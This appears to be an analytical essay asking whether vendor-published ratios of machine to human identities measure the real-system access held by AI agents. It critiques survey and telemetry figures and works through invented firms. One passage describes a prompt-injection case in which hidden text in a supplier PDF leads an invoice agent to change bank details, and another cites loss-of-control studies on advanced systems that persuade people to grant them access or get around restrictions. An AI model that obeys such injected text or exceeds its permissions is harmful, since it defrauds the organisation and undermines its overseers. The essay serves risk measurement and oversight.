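# Machine identity and credential counts as a measure of the access held by AI agents

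## Machine identities, credentials and the inference from their number

A machine identity, often called a non-human identity (NHI), is an identity in a computer system that belongs to software or a device rather than a person. Almost every automated task in an organisation needs one, such as copying a database at night, charging a web shop customer's card through a bank, or connecting a printer to the office network. Security software companies publish counts of these identities, usually as a ratio to human ones, and the ratios are high. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), for instance, gives 109 machine identities for every human one.

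The same companies increasingly name AI agents as a cause of the growth in machine identities. An AI agent is a system in which a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It sends the email or books the payment, where a plain chatbot would only suggest the wording. If agents are behind the growth, the counts might also show how much access to real systems agents now hold, which interests people outside the security business. Few people measure that access directly, whereas counts of machine identities already exist. Whether the counts can be used to measure it depends on how software logs in to other software.

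### How software gets access

Suppose a program requests a list of customers from a database. The database must check which program sent the request and whether that program is allowed to have the list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls the first check authentication and the second authorization. A program can pass the first and fail the second, because proving its identity does not entitle it to everything.

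- An *identity* is the entry by which an organisation's systems recognise one particular person, program or device.
- An *account* is the record on a given system that lets an identity log in there. One identity may have accounts on several systems.
- A *credential* is what a holder presents to prove an identity: a password, key, token or certificate. An identity can have several at once, and several programs can share one.
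- A *permission* is a rule that lets an identity perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading the customer table.
- A *session* is the stretch of time after a successful login during which the system accepts further requests without a fresh proof. When it ends, the identity and its permissions remain.

People in the industry often don't distinguish clearly between identities and credentials. Activant Capital, an investment firm, explains that an identity is the registered entity and that credentials verify it, but then lists API keys among the best-known non-human identities. The glossary in *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) likewise lists API tokens alongside service accounts and AI agents. This causes problems only when someone counts identities. A program with one account and three keys is one identity under the strict definition, but could be four if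 keys also count as identities.

A *service account* is an account created for a program to log in with. An *API key* is a fixed string that lets a program call a service through its application programming interface (API), the set of requests that the service accepts from other software. The key usually works until someone withdraws it. Surapani and colleagues class such keys as bearer secrets, meaning that anyone who has the key can use it, so the service cannot tell the intended program from a thief with a copy.

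An *OAuth token* lets one application act on another within stated limits, often on a user's behalf. Suppose someone wants a travel app to find flight bookings in her email. The app sends her to the mail provider, which asks whether she agrees to let the app read her messages. If she agrees, the provider issues a token, so she doesn't have to give the app her password. The app attaches the token to each later request, and the mail service checks what it covers and whether it has expired. The limits are fairly crude. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission to send email does not specify the task, the recipient or the content.

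A *certificate* is a file in which a trusted authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. A program that presents a certificate proves that it holds the matching private key without sending the key. A *cloud role* is a named bundle of permissions at a company that rents out computing, such as Amazon or Microsoft. A program that takes on the role receives a temporary credential. Several programs can share a role, and a program can use more than one, so here too the number of entries in an inventory need not match the number of programs at work.

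### Two rows in a register

Take an invented firm with two pieces of automation. The first is a backup job. At two every morning it reads the customer database, writes a copy to a storage service and deletes copies older than thirty days. The second is an AI agent that handles invoices: it reads the mail that suppliers send, compares each invoice with the purchase orders, drafts payments and writes back when something does not match. An administrator gives each a service account and an API key. The firm's identity register then contains these rows:

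| Name | Type | Credential | Owner | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| svc-backup | service account | API key | IT operations | 3 March |
| svc-invoices | service account | API key | Finance | 10 March |

A count of machine identities will total two. Apart from a hint in the names, the rows don't show that one identity belongs to an AI agent and the other to a forty-line script.

The difference is in what decides how the account is used. A programmer wrote the steps of the backup job, so anyone can read them to learn what it will do tonight. In the invoice agent, a model chooses the next action at run time, after it has seen the invoice. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, an engineer can draw a flow chart in advance for a conventional program but not for an agent, because what the agent needs at step four depends on what it decided at step three. If a supplier's PDF contained a line in small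 print saying to change the supplier's bank details, the backup job would only copy the file. The agent's model may treat the line as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection, and the resulting request would carry a valid key.

This changes how well a list of permissions indicates behaviour. The backup job may well have permission to delete the whole database, but its script contains no such step, so the permission matters mainly if someone steals the key or rewrites the script. The agent, however, might take any permitted action on any given night.

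Ordinary automation that follows a fixed routine is also dangerous when it has wide access. The leading example of harm in Kurtz and Krawiecka's paper is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company hit 8.5 million systems and cost the Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion. They call the updater an "automated software update agent", though no language model controlled it. Such access is not AI access, and a measure that combines the two will be a poor guide to either.

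Surapani and colleagues list four properties that set an agent's identity apart from that of a conventional service account. The invoice agent has, or could easily come to have, all of them:

- *Interpretive autonomy.* The agent decides which operation seems relevant, so attaching the key to the name "invoice agent" does not settle what the key will do.
- *Ephemerality and compositionality.* The agent may start helpers for a batch of invoices and shut them down minutes later. The payments they drafted stay.
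- *Dynamic capability acquisition.* What the agent can do depends on its current list of tools. If someone adds a tool that edits supplier records, its powers grow without any new code and perhaps without any new row in the register.
- *Multi-hop traversal.* A request may pass through a main agent, a helper and two or three services before anything happens, and the accounting system at the far end may see only a key.

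Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that agents are easy to copy, which complicates any count. They divide non-human identities into four types: the trained model, the agent (a model configured with instructions and tools), the workload (one running process) and the delegated identity (a grant from a person or an organisation). One agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at the same time, so the firm might truthfully report one invoice agent or several thousand. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, raises the same problem with an imaginary agent that launches seventeen copies of itself. It considers whether the copies are one agent because they start out identical or because they act together. The paper addresses this question to determine which human should answer for which act, but a ratio that includes agents also requires a rule for counting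 copies.

Agents and credentials also fail to match in the other direction. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud infrastructure and payments at once. Monitoring network connections does not solve the problem, because an agent and a chat program look the same on that evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unapproved agents on company computers, observes that a connection to a model service shows that a process connects to a model, but not whether it takes actions.

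### Delegated access

If identities are not the thing of interest, something else has to be, and it needs a definition precise enough to compare with a count. Call it *delegated access*: the actions on real systems that people or organisations have enabled an AI agent to take. It is a set of entries, each with four parts: an agent, a resource, a permitted action and a period. For the invoice agent the set might look like this:

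| Agent | Resource | Permitted action | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice agent | invoice mailbox | read messages | from 10 March, no end date |
| invoice agent | invoice mailbox | send replies | from 10 March, no end date |
| invoice agent | purchase orders | read | from 10 March, no end date |
| invoice agent | payment system | draft payments | from 10 March, no end date |
| invoice agent | payment system | release payments under €500 | trial, April to June |

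That makes five entries against one row in the register, and access and the count can change independently. If the finance manager removes the €500 limit, access grows but the register stays the same. If the administrator replaces the agent's one key with a separate key for each of the three systems, a count that includes keys goes up by two with no change in access. And if the firm replaces the backup script with an agent and lets it keep the old account, everything that account may do becomes AI access without a new identity. Palo Alto Networks describes companies doing this, grafting AI "brains" onto service accounts they have relied on for years.

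The word "enabled" in the definition covers two conditions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a policy study of how people might lose control of AI systems, separates *affordances*, the means of affecting the world that are available to a system, from *permissions*, the authorizations to use them. A system with permission to publish posts but no connection to the website cannot publish, and neither can one with the connection and no permission. An entry belongs in the set only when both are in place. (Others cut the field more finely. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights.)

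Delegated access also differs from *reach*, which is everything a holder can read or change with the credentials available to it. If somebody leaves an administrator's password in a file that the invoice agent can open, the agent's reach includes whatever the password unlocks, although nobody delegated that access.

The number of entries is only a rough measure of the set. Permission to release any payment matters more than permission to read the canteen menu, and entries can combine. Reading customer records and sending email are each fairly harmless alone, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues include this combination among their threats, and they name limiting such accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in the field. No single number will capture delegated access perfectly, but a proxy (a quantity that people measure because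 they think it moves with another that is harder to measure) may still be useful if it gets the broad direction right.

A misaligned AI system pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives people concerned about such systems a reason to track the access AI agents hold. It argues that a system's capabilities and tendencies are hard to act on at present, because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities are necessary for a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. It proposes working instead on where a system is deployed, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. An organisation decides these things and could in principle write them down.

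The same study describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, so that misalignment or a malfunction would be enough to trigger one. The study also claims that most paths from such a state end badly, but this rests on a theoretical map of possible futures, and the study itself describes it as speculative. The case for tracking access needs only the weaker claim that a misaligned system can do less with little access than with a lot. A hazard analysis in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) supports a similar point. The first of the eight hazardous states it lists is an AI system whose technical permissions exceed what its task requires.

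Access contributes to risk but does not measure it. An agent with broad permissions and a weak model may be less worrying than a highly capable one with a few well-chosen credentials, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that advanced systems might persuade people to grant them more access or find ways around restrictions. Still, access is the component of risk that leaves records in ordinary business systems, though outsiders rarely see them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that policymakers have limited information about how developers and deployers test and monitor emerging risks. Outsiders can examine agents' tools directly, as *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) did for 177,436 tools, or make do with identity counts.

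### From the count to access

Writers who use these counts in place of a direct measure of access seldom say that they are drawing an inference. Kelleher (2025) comes closest, in *What to do about unsecured AI agents*, an article for the World Economic Forum. Eric Kelleher is president of Okta, a company that sells identity management. He writes that companies are moving agents quickly into production and that, as a result, the number of "non-human and agentic identities" should pass 45 billion by the end of 2025, more than twelve times the world's workforce. He then discusses the danger of agents with too many permissions. Kelleher claims that deploying agents increases the number of identities. His article encourages readers to make the reverse inference, from the 45 billion identities to how much agents can do, but he does not defend it.

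Some sources that repeat these figures present them as counts of AI agents or use them as evidence about agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka repeat the 45 billion figure, with the same comparison to the workforce, but omit the words "non-human and" and describe it as a volume of "agentic identities". A headline in The Sociable's *'New Cyber Order' is here* gives a ratio of eighty "agentic AI identities" to every human one. This resembles the ratio of more than eighty to one that Kurtz and Krawiecka give for agents, service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows combined. Otsuka and colleagues use more careful terms, but they also cite a ratio for all non-human identities, 144 to one, to show that agents have outgrown the infrastructure meant for people. Palo Alto Networks cautions that not every machine identity is "suddenly agentic".

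Nobody seems to have set out the inference as an argument and defended it. It is mostly implied, which makes it hard to criticise fairly. A charitable reconstruction needs four premises:

1. The reports count the machine identities that exist.
2. A known or stable share of those identities belongs to AI agents.
3. Agents' access runs through identities recorded as theirs.
4. Identities are alike enough in permissions and lifetime for their number to stand for access.

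The conclusion is that a rising count of machine identities shows rising access for AI agents.

A little arithmetic makes the role of each premise visible. Let *N* be the number of machine identities, *s* the share of them that belongs to agents, and *w* the average amount of access that comes with one agent identity. For simplicity, measure access in entries and ignore how long they last and how much damage each could do. The access that runs through agents' own identities is then *N* × *s* × *w*. If this is a fraction *c* of all the access that agents have, the total is

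*A* = *N* × *s* × *w* / *c*.

The reports supply *N*, or so the first premise has it. The other three premises concern *s*, *c* and *w* in turn.

Suppose the invented firm has 1,000 machine identities. Agents own 20 of them, or 2 per cent, each with five entries, for a total of 100. Agents get another 100 entries by working through employees' logins, so *c* is one half and their total access is 200 entries. The next year the firm splits an old application into many small services, each with its own identity. The count rises to 1,500, but the agents' access is still 200. Suppose instead that the count stays at 1,000 while the firm gives each of the 20 agent identities fifteen entries instead of five. The access that runs through those identities then triples.

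Neither story proves that the inference fails in practice, but both show what its defender has to rule out. The defender does not have to show that the three quantities stay constant. If agents own a growing share of identities while *w* and *c* hold steady, access grows faster than the count, so the count understates the growth. The conclusion is wrong only if *s* × *w* / *c* falls fast enough to cancel the growth in *N*. That could happen if most of the new identities belong to ordinary software, if new agent identities have much narrower permissions than old ones, or if agents that used to borrow employees' logins receive their own accounts. In the last case, a firm's count would rise because it had tidied up its records, although its agents could do nothing new.

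Kelleher touches on the third premise when he writes that each agent requires a unique identity. This is sensible advice, but the inference depends on companies already giving each agent its own identity, and whether they do is an empirical question.

### Level, trend and ranking

How strong the premises need to be depends on what the count is used for. A proxy can track the *level* of a quantity (how much there is now), its *trend* (whether it is rising or falling, and how fast) or the *ranking* of organisations by how much they have. Tracking one well does not guarantee tracking the others, just as a clock set ten minutes fast shows the wrong time but still measures an hour correctly.

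The level is the most demanding to estimate, because getting from 109 machine identities per person to an amount of AI access requires actual values for *s*, *w* and *c*. An error in any of them changes the estimate in proportion. If the true share of agents is 2 per cent and the analyst assumes 20 per cent, the estimate is ten times too high. A regulator who wanted to know how exposed a country's hospitals are would need the level, or at least its order of magnitude.

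An analyst can estimate the trend despite unknown values if those values stay roughly constant or drift in a known direction. This is the use that the published reports come closest to supporting, since they appear regularly and headline the growth from one edition to the next. However, each edition must count the same things in the same kind of organisation. A change in definition, say from accounts alone to accounts plus tokens, produces a jump unrelated to agents.

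Ranking organisations by count requires the relationship between count and AI access to be similar across them at a given moment. This is a separate condition, and it can fail even when the trend within each organisation is sound. An old bank might have 200,000 machine identities, nearly all of them certificates and service accounts that predate language models, while a young company has 400, of which 60 belong to agents that can change the live systems its customers use. Each count might track that organisation's AI access fairly well from year to year, but an inspector who could visit only one and chose by count would visit the bank.

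## What the published ratios count

Figures from 2025 and 2026 range from 17 machine identities per human to 144, and one company put 40,000 in a headline. If the first premise holds and the publishers count the machine identities that exist, their results should at least roughly agree.

Some of the figures come from surveys of managers. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), a press release from a seller of identity security software, gives 82 machine identities for every human. The next edition of the same survey, which Palo Alto Networks published, gives 109, 79 of them AI agents. In a separate survey by the software company ManageEngine, nearly half of the organisations reported ratios above 100 to one, and some sectors reported 500, according to Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*.

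Other figures come from telemetry, the data that a security company's product automatically records on its customers' systems. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives 144 non-human identities per human, up from 92 a year earlier. Veza (2025), which sells software for tracking permissions, gives 17. Sysdig monitors programs that run in the cloud, and the averages in its *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) work out at about 45, or 35 after it removed some extreme cases. Sysdig (2026) later reported that humans make up 2.8 per cent of the identities in its customers' cloud environments, which also works out at about 35 to one if all the rest are machines.

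The backup company Rubrik belongs in neither group. In *Identity Is a Major Risk. And It’s Going to Get Worse* (2025), its research unit, Rubrik Zero Labs, put the ratio at 45, and as high as 100 in some companies, but gave no source or method for either number.

| Publisher | Machine identities per human | Method and sample | Counted as machine identities | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk, 2025 | 82 | survey of 2,600 decision makers | no definition in the release | "humans" |
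| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 109 | survey of 2,930 decision makers | service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities, AI agents | "humans" |
| ManageEngine, 2026, in Help Net Security | above 100 at nearly half of organisations | survey of 515 identity and security leaders, US and Canada | service accounts, API keys, bots, agents, certificates | human identities |
| Entro Security, first half of 2025 | 144 (92 a year earlier) | telemetry, over 27 million identities | non-human identities, such as service accounts and bots | human identities |
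| Veza, 2025 | 17 | telemetry, "millions of identities" at large companies | workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools, certificates | human users |
| Sysdig, 2025 | 45, or 35 after filtering | telemetry, customers' cloud accounts | service accounts | user accounts in the cloud |
| Sysdig, 2026 | about 35 | telemetry, hundreds of thousands of cloud identities | all non-human identities in the cloud | human users |
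| Rubrik Zero Labs, 2025 | 45 | none given | API tokens, certificates, containers, automation tools, service accounts | human users |

### Asking managers

The market research firm Vanson Bourne carried out both the CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks surveys. It questioned 2,600 cybersecurity decision makers at organisations with at least 500 employees for the 2025 edition, and 2,930 in the same twenty countries and territories in March and April 2026. About 86 per cent of the 2026 respondents were top executives (34.7 per cent) or senior managers (51.1 per cent).

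The 109 is an average of what respondents reported about their own organisations, not a count taken from their systems, so its accuracy depends on how they knew. A manager whose company keeps a complete inventory can look the number up. But only 12 per cent of ManageEngine's respondents had automated the management of machine identities from creation to removal, and many organisations tracked them ad hoc or through occasional reviews. CyberArk's own release describes machine identities as "mostly unknown and uncontrolled within organizations". If that is right, the 82 is an average of estimates from people whose organisations don't know about most of their machine identities.

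The seniority of the respondents is another reason to doubt the ratios. Palo Alto Networks found that 54 per cent of top executives believed their organisation was completely effective at continuously limiting every identity to the minimum permissions, while 61 per cent of the practitioners who do the work disagreed. ManageEngine found a similar gap over how well organisations can see their machine identities, with senior leaders again more confident. These findings suggest that most of the answers come from people who don't work closely with the records, but they don't show that executives overestimate the ratio. Executives could just as easily forget whole categories of identity and guess too low.

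Averaging the guesses of 2,930 respondents mostly cancels out their random errors, but even a larger sample would not remove an error that most respondents share.

One result in the 2026 survey hints at how loose the answers may be. Over the following twelve months, respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77 per cent and human identities by 56 per cent. Few companies plan to increase their staff by half in a year. Perhaps respondents understood "human identities" as accounts or logins, of which one employee can have many, or perhaps they were guessing. In the first case 109 to one is not a ratio of machines to people at all. (Taken at face value, the two forecasts would raise the ratio only to about 124, since most of the growth in the numerator would be matched in the denominator.)

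The 2026 report also omits details readers need to interpret the average. It gives neither the wording of the ratio question nor the distribution of answers, though it prints the wording of several other questions and, for one about the share of staff with access to company data, shows how the answers spread over ten bands. It calls 109 an "average" without specifying mean or median, and it has no rule for extreme answers.

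That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose five companies report ratios of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 500. The mean is 114 and the median is 20, so "an average of 114" would misrepresent four of the five. Ratios have no upper limit, and a single heavily automated firm with few employees can raise the mean substantially. Vendors can easily address this by reporting both figures. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), another security company's survey, puts the mean cost of an identity breach at $1.64 million and the median at $750,000. ManageEngine's result also gives some information about the median. If slightly fewer than half of organisations are above 100 to one, the median organisation is at or below that ratio.

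Surveys have the advantage of reaching companies that have not bought any particular product. They record what security managers in many countries believe about their own organisations, and if the questions stay the same, they can show whether those beliefs change.

### Scanning customers' systems

Ratios based on telemetry use counts of actual accounts and credentials instead of guesses. A scanner connects to a company's cloud services, code repositories and business applications, retrieves the accounts and credentials it finds, and sorts them into human and machine. The count includes only those the scanner can find and recognise.

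These counts depend heavily on what the scanning tool covers. Entro's product covers more than 1,000 types of non-human identity and agent and more than 1,200 types of credential, in over 70 kinds of source, according to FinTech Global's *SailPoint acquires Entro to bolster non-human identity* (2026). If Entro adds a connection to another business application, its customers' counts may rise the same day, even though their systems haven't changed. A rise from one year to the next may therefore come partly from better scanning. Sysdig's figures cover only cloud environments, so they leave out whatever customers run on their own premises.

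A vendor's customers are not a random sample of companies. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*, describes Entro's customers as organisations that already give priority to securing non-human identities. He infers that excessive administrator rights are probably more common at other companies. The direction of the bias in the ratio is harder to guess. Customers' ratios could be unusually high, because a company with few machine identities has little reason to buy a product that manages them. They could also be unusually low if customers have used the product to delete thousands of old accounts.

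Sysdig had trouble separating people from machines. Its customers had up to 67 times as many "users" on Microsoft's Azure cloud as on Amazon's or Google's. Azure relies on a directory that Microsoft's office programs also use, and the count went up each time somebody logged in to a new application. An employee with access to Outlook, OneDrive, OneNote, PowerPoint, Excel and Word counted as seven users. People can also be undercounted. Nearly 15 per cent of organisations had no connected user accounts at all, probably because their employees log in through an outside service and so use the cloud every day without appearing in the denominator.

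Veza's 17 to one raises the same question, and here a rough check is possible. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* gives more of the underlying numbers:

- 3.8 million dormant accounts are 38 per cent of all users registered with identity providers (services that handle logins for many applications). That implies about 10 million registered users.
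- 78,000 former employees with working credentials are 3 per cent of "all users", which implies only about 2.6 million.
- 2,188 machine identities are about 0.01 per cent of all machine identities. That implies about 22 million, although the percentage is so heavily rounded that anything from 15 to 44 million would fit.

Veza would have to divide this total by roughly 1 to 2.6 million people to get 17 machine identities per human. Dividing by the 10 million registered users instead would give a ratio between 1.5 and 4.4, so the same data could apparently have produced a headline of three to one. This does not prove how Veza calculated its ratio, since the company also "normalized" its findings across customers and its release does not explain how.

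Of these companies, Sysdig discloses the most about extreme cases. Its unfiltered average was 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per organisation, and one customer had more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. After Sysdig removed the 11 per cent of organisations with excessive numbers of users or service accounts, which had accounted for most of both totals, the averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts. The ratio of service accounts to users fell much less, from 45 to 35, because both averages fell.

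### One firm, four counts

A more basic problem for both telemetry and surveys is that the definitions in the table differ on what counts as one identity. Sysdig's 2025 figure counts service accounts. Palo Alto Networks, ManageEngine and Veza add certificates and various keys or tokens, and Rubrik's list includes containers, which are packaged programs that run in isolation from one another. Even a single company may use "identity" in two ways. Cabra writes that each new identity brings new secrets, as if the two were separate, while Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025) gives API keys and application tokens as examples of non-human identities.

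A hypothetical firm has 200 employees and 400 service accounts. Its programs use 2,600 API keys and tokens, since a program needs a separate one for most of the outside services it calls. The firm also has 5,000 certificates, mostly for internal services, laptops and phones. It runs 25 small jobs that each start a new container every minute and shut it down when the work is done, which adds up to 36,000 containers a day.

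| What the analyst counts | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| service accounts | 400 | 2 |
| the above, plus API keys and tokens | 3,000 | 15 |
| the above, plus certificates | 8,000 | 40 |
| the above, plus containers started in one day | 44,000 | 220 |

All four counts correctly describe the same firm on the same day, with the same software doing the same work. The largest ratio is 110 times the smallest, and the difference has little to do with access.

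The containers also make the count depend on the period it covers. At most 25 of them exist at any moment, which leaves the ratio at 40, but over a million exist at some point during a month. The example is fairly realistic, as Sysdig found that 60 per cent of its customers' containers live for a minute or less. A firm that moves a job from a permanent server to short-lived containers could greatly increase its monthly count without giving any software new access.

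The denominator can also distort the ratio. If each of the 200 employees appears as seven users, as in Sysdig's Azure example, the firm has 1,400 "humans" and only 400 service accounts, so its machine identities are in the minority.

Differences in definition don't explain the whole spread in the published ratios. Veza's definition is broader than Sysdig's, which by itself should make its ratio higher, but its ratio is about half as large. Differences between the companies' customers, or in how each company counts humans, must outweigh the difference in definition. It is therefore hard to adjust one company's ratio for comparison with another's, because a reader would need to know about all of these differences.

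### Entro's rise from 92 to 144

Entro's two figures show the most dramatic growth, and we can use them to check whether that growth comes from machine identities. The ratio rose from 92 to 144 in a year, or by about 56 per cent. Cabra, Entro's director of product marketing, gives that percentage and reports that non-human identities grew by 44 per cent over the same year.

The two percentages differ because a ratio has two parts. With a constant number of humans, growth of 44 per cent would have taken the ratio from 92 to 92 × 1.44, or about 132. To reach 144, the number of humans must have changed by a factor of

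1.44 × 92 / 144 = 0.92,

which is a fall of about 8 per cent. If both of Entro's percentages describe the same group of companies, those companies had 8 per cent fewer human identities than the year before.

A change in the sample seems a more likely explanation for this than mass layoffs at Entro's customers. A young company gains customers, and if the new ones are smaller and more automated than the old, the average number of employees per customer falls and the ratio rises, even if no single customer has changed. Entro may also have changed how it counts people, for example by removing duplicate accounts.

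Another, innocent explanation is that the 144 may be an average of each customer's ratio rather than total machine identities divided by total humans, in which case the equation above does not apply. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has 10,000 machine identities, and a company with 10 employees has 2,000. Their ratios are 10 and 200, which average 105, but together they have 12,000 machine identities and 1,010 employees, or about 12 to one. Growth in the smaller company's machine identities would move the average ratio far more than the total number of machine identities.

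The baseline of 92 may also not be comparable with the 144. In its first research publication, Entro describes using a mixture of customer data, other organisations' reports and surveys, and acknowledges that the customer data may be biased towards its own customers' concerns. If the 92 came from that mixture and the 144 came from telemetry alone, the two figures were produced by different methods.

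Entro's 44 per cent growth figure is more useful than its ratio for judging AI access, because the argument that more machine identities mean more access starts with the number of identities, not the number per employee. A firm that dismisses a fifth of its staff raises its ratio by a quarter, even if its software gains no access. But the 44 per cent indicates real growth only if Entro compared the same customers, with the same scanner coverage, in both years.

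### How the figures spread

Most people see these ratios in news articles or other companies' marketing, which usually omit the method. Sysdig's 40,000 is the extreme case. The 2025 report gives averages of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, and calls this "a 40,000x difference". The ratio is about 45 to 1 and the difference is 40,690, so somebody appears to have mistaken the difference for the ratio. Sysdig (2025) then put "40,000 to 1" in the headline of its press release.

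Infosecurity Magazine's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans Increasing Risk Seven-Fold* repeated the 40,000-to-1 ratio. Quinn also printed it in *Machine Identities Now Outnumber Humans 40,000 to 1*, then two paragraphs later gave the two averages that contradict it. Techzine's reporter was suspicious of the figure in *Sysdig scores security* and considered what would follow "if this figure is even 20% true". But a fifth of 40,000 is 8,000, still about 175 times the ratio in Sysdig's data.

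More publications repeated CyberArk's ratio of 82 to one. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Identity Crisis* fairly cites it, stating that "by some measures" non-human identities outnumber human users by 82 to one, with a footnote to CyberArk's summary of its survey. TechRadar's *AI agents are fuelling an identity and security crisis for organizations* then presents the ratio as new research from Rubrik and names AI agents as the cause of the surge in these identities. All three figures come from one set of interviews by Vanson Bourne, though a reader who finds them under three different names might take them for separate confirmations.

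Rubrik's earlier ratio of 45 to one has been cited in a similar way. Rubrik published it without a source, and fourteen months later an article in The Hacker News (2026) cited it as "research from Rubrik Zero Labs".

A summary credited to Entro Security on the website of the Non-Human & AI Identity Journal describes the company's ratio of 144 to one as a 44 per cent increase, but 44 per cent is the growth in identities. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* correctly gives the increase in the ratio as 56 per cent. Its reporter sought comment from Entro's chief executive and from executives at two other security companies, BeyondTrust and Keeper Security, and none of the people he quotes questions how Entro arrived at the ratio. Otsuka and colleagues use a ratio in their argument about agents that matches Entro's.

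### The case for the ratios

The publishers could reply that these objections affect the exact numbers but not the broad finding that machine identities far outnumber human ones. According to Vanson Bourne's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025), the firm has worked on the CyberArk survey since 2018 and keeps the scope and sample comparable so that selected findings can be tracked from year to year. The samples are large and international. Companies with different products, customers and methods also all report the same broad finding.

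Every published ratio above is at least 17. Veza's might fall to low single figures with a different denominator, but nobody reports that people outnumber machine identities. Whether the true ratio is 35 or 109 may not matter much to security staff who have to manage all these accounts and keys, but it matters a great deal for estimating how much access AI agents have.

The publishers also profit from large numbers. Palo Alto Networks ends its report by introducing Idira, its product for securing human, AI and machine identities, and its web page for the first chapter invites readers to contact sales. SailPoint, another identity security company, has since bought Entro. The Jerusalem Post cites reports that put the price at about $200 million.

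This doesn't make the figures false, and Veza had the same incentive when it published its figure of 17. The incentive shows more clearly in the choice of headline number. Sysdig's report calls its filtered averages "more realistic", but the press release led with 40,000. SailPoint made a much safer claim when it completed its purchase of Entro. Pulse 2.0's *SailPoint Completes Acquisition Of Entro Security* gives the claim as only that non-human identities have come to outnumber human ones in many environments.

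The evidence for a rising ratio is weaker than the headlines make it seem. The survey ratio rose by a third between 2025 and 2026, and Entro's rose by more than half between 2024 and 2025, but Sysdig's was 35 in 2025, after Sysdig removed extreme cases, and about 35 in 2026. If the 2026 figure includes such cases, it should be compared with the unfiltered 2025 figure of 45, which would mean the ratio fell. Over the same year, the number of AI-specific software packages in Sysdig's data grew 25-fold. Packages are software components, not agents, so this does not directly test whether agents create identities. But it does show that AI software can spread quickly through a group of companies while their ratio of machine to human identities stays about the same.

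That leaves the rise from 82 to 109 as the best-documented trend. Both surveys used the same survey firm, covered the same countries and had a similar number of respondents. But the samples may differ. CyberArk's release specifies organisations with at least 500 employees, whereas Palo Alto Networks describes its sample by revenue, starting at $10.1 million a year, and mentions no minimum number of employees. The definition of a machine identity may also have changed. Palo Alto Networks lists service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens and workload identities, "and now AI agents". If respondents left agents out of their estimates in 2025 and included them in 2026, part of the increase comes from the new wording. The size of that part depends on how many agents the respondents thought they had.

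## How many machine identities belong to AI agents

The respondents thought they had a great many AI agents. According to Palo Alto Networks, 79 of the 109 machine identities per human (72 per cent) are AI agents. If that is right, the second premise is well supported, because the share *s* of machine identities that belongs to agents is known and a count of machine identities is largely a count of agents.

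The same survey offers some support. Ninety-nine per cent of respondents said their organisation uses AI agents. Forty-nine per cent expected AI and large language models to drive the increase in identities over the next 12 months, the same share that named "machine identities" and more than named new cloud applications (41 per cent) or general business growth (39 per cent). Agents are also easy to create in bulk, so a large number is not implausible.

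But neither result shows how many agents there are, so neither supports the figure of 79. A company with a single tool that summarises meetings counts towards the 99 per cent. The 49 per cent is the share of respondents who named AI as a cause of the growth in identities, and it could be that high even if AI caused only a twentieth of that growth. (The other leading answer is nearly circular, since it attributes the growth in identities to machine identities.)

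### Thirty left over

Subtracting 79 from 109 leaves 30 ordinary machine identities per human, meaning service accounts, keys, certificates and the rest. A year earlier, the survey that CyberArk published before Palo Alto Networks bought the company gave 82 machine identities of all kinds. For a firm that had 5,000 human identities in both years, the averages work out like this:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
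|---|---|---|
| all machine identities | 410,000 | 545,000 |
| AI agents | not published | 395,000 |
| ordinary machine identities | not published | 150,000 |

If the firm had no agents in 2025, its ordinary machine identities fell from 410,000 to 150,000, or by 63 per cent, in a single year. That is hard to explain, because the firm would have had to find and retire about a quarter of a million accounts, keys and certificates, and CyberArk complained that companies don't know where most of these are. The fall is smaller if the firm's human identities grew over the year, but even growth of 56 per cent, the rate that respondents expect for the coming year, leaves a fall of 43 per cent.

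Agents might instead have taken over existing accounts, as when a company connects a model to a service account it already has. The firm would then have converted 260,000 accounts in a year, more than a thousand every working day, and created 135,000 new ones for agents. The total count would be a very poor guide to the trend, because it rose by a third while the number of agents went from zero to 395,000.

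If ordinary identities stayed at 30 per human, then 52 agents per human already existed in 2025, and the agents' share rose only from 63 to 72 per cent. This is the best case for the second premise, because the count can track the trend when the share changes so little. But CyberArk sells identity security, and if it had found 52 agents per employee, it would surely have put that in the headline of its 2025 release. The release instead treats agents as still arriving. It discusses what holds companies back from adopting them, and the company's chief strategy officer says that their privileged access "will represent" a new kind of threat.

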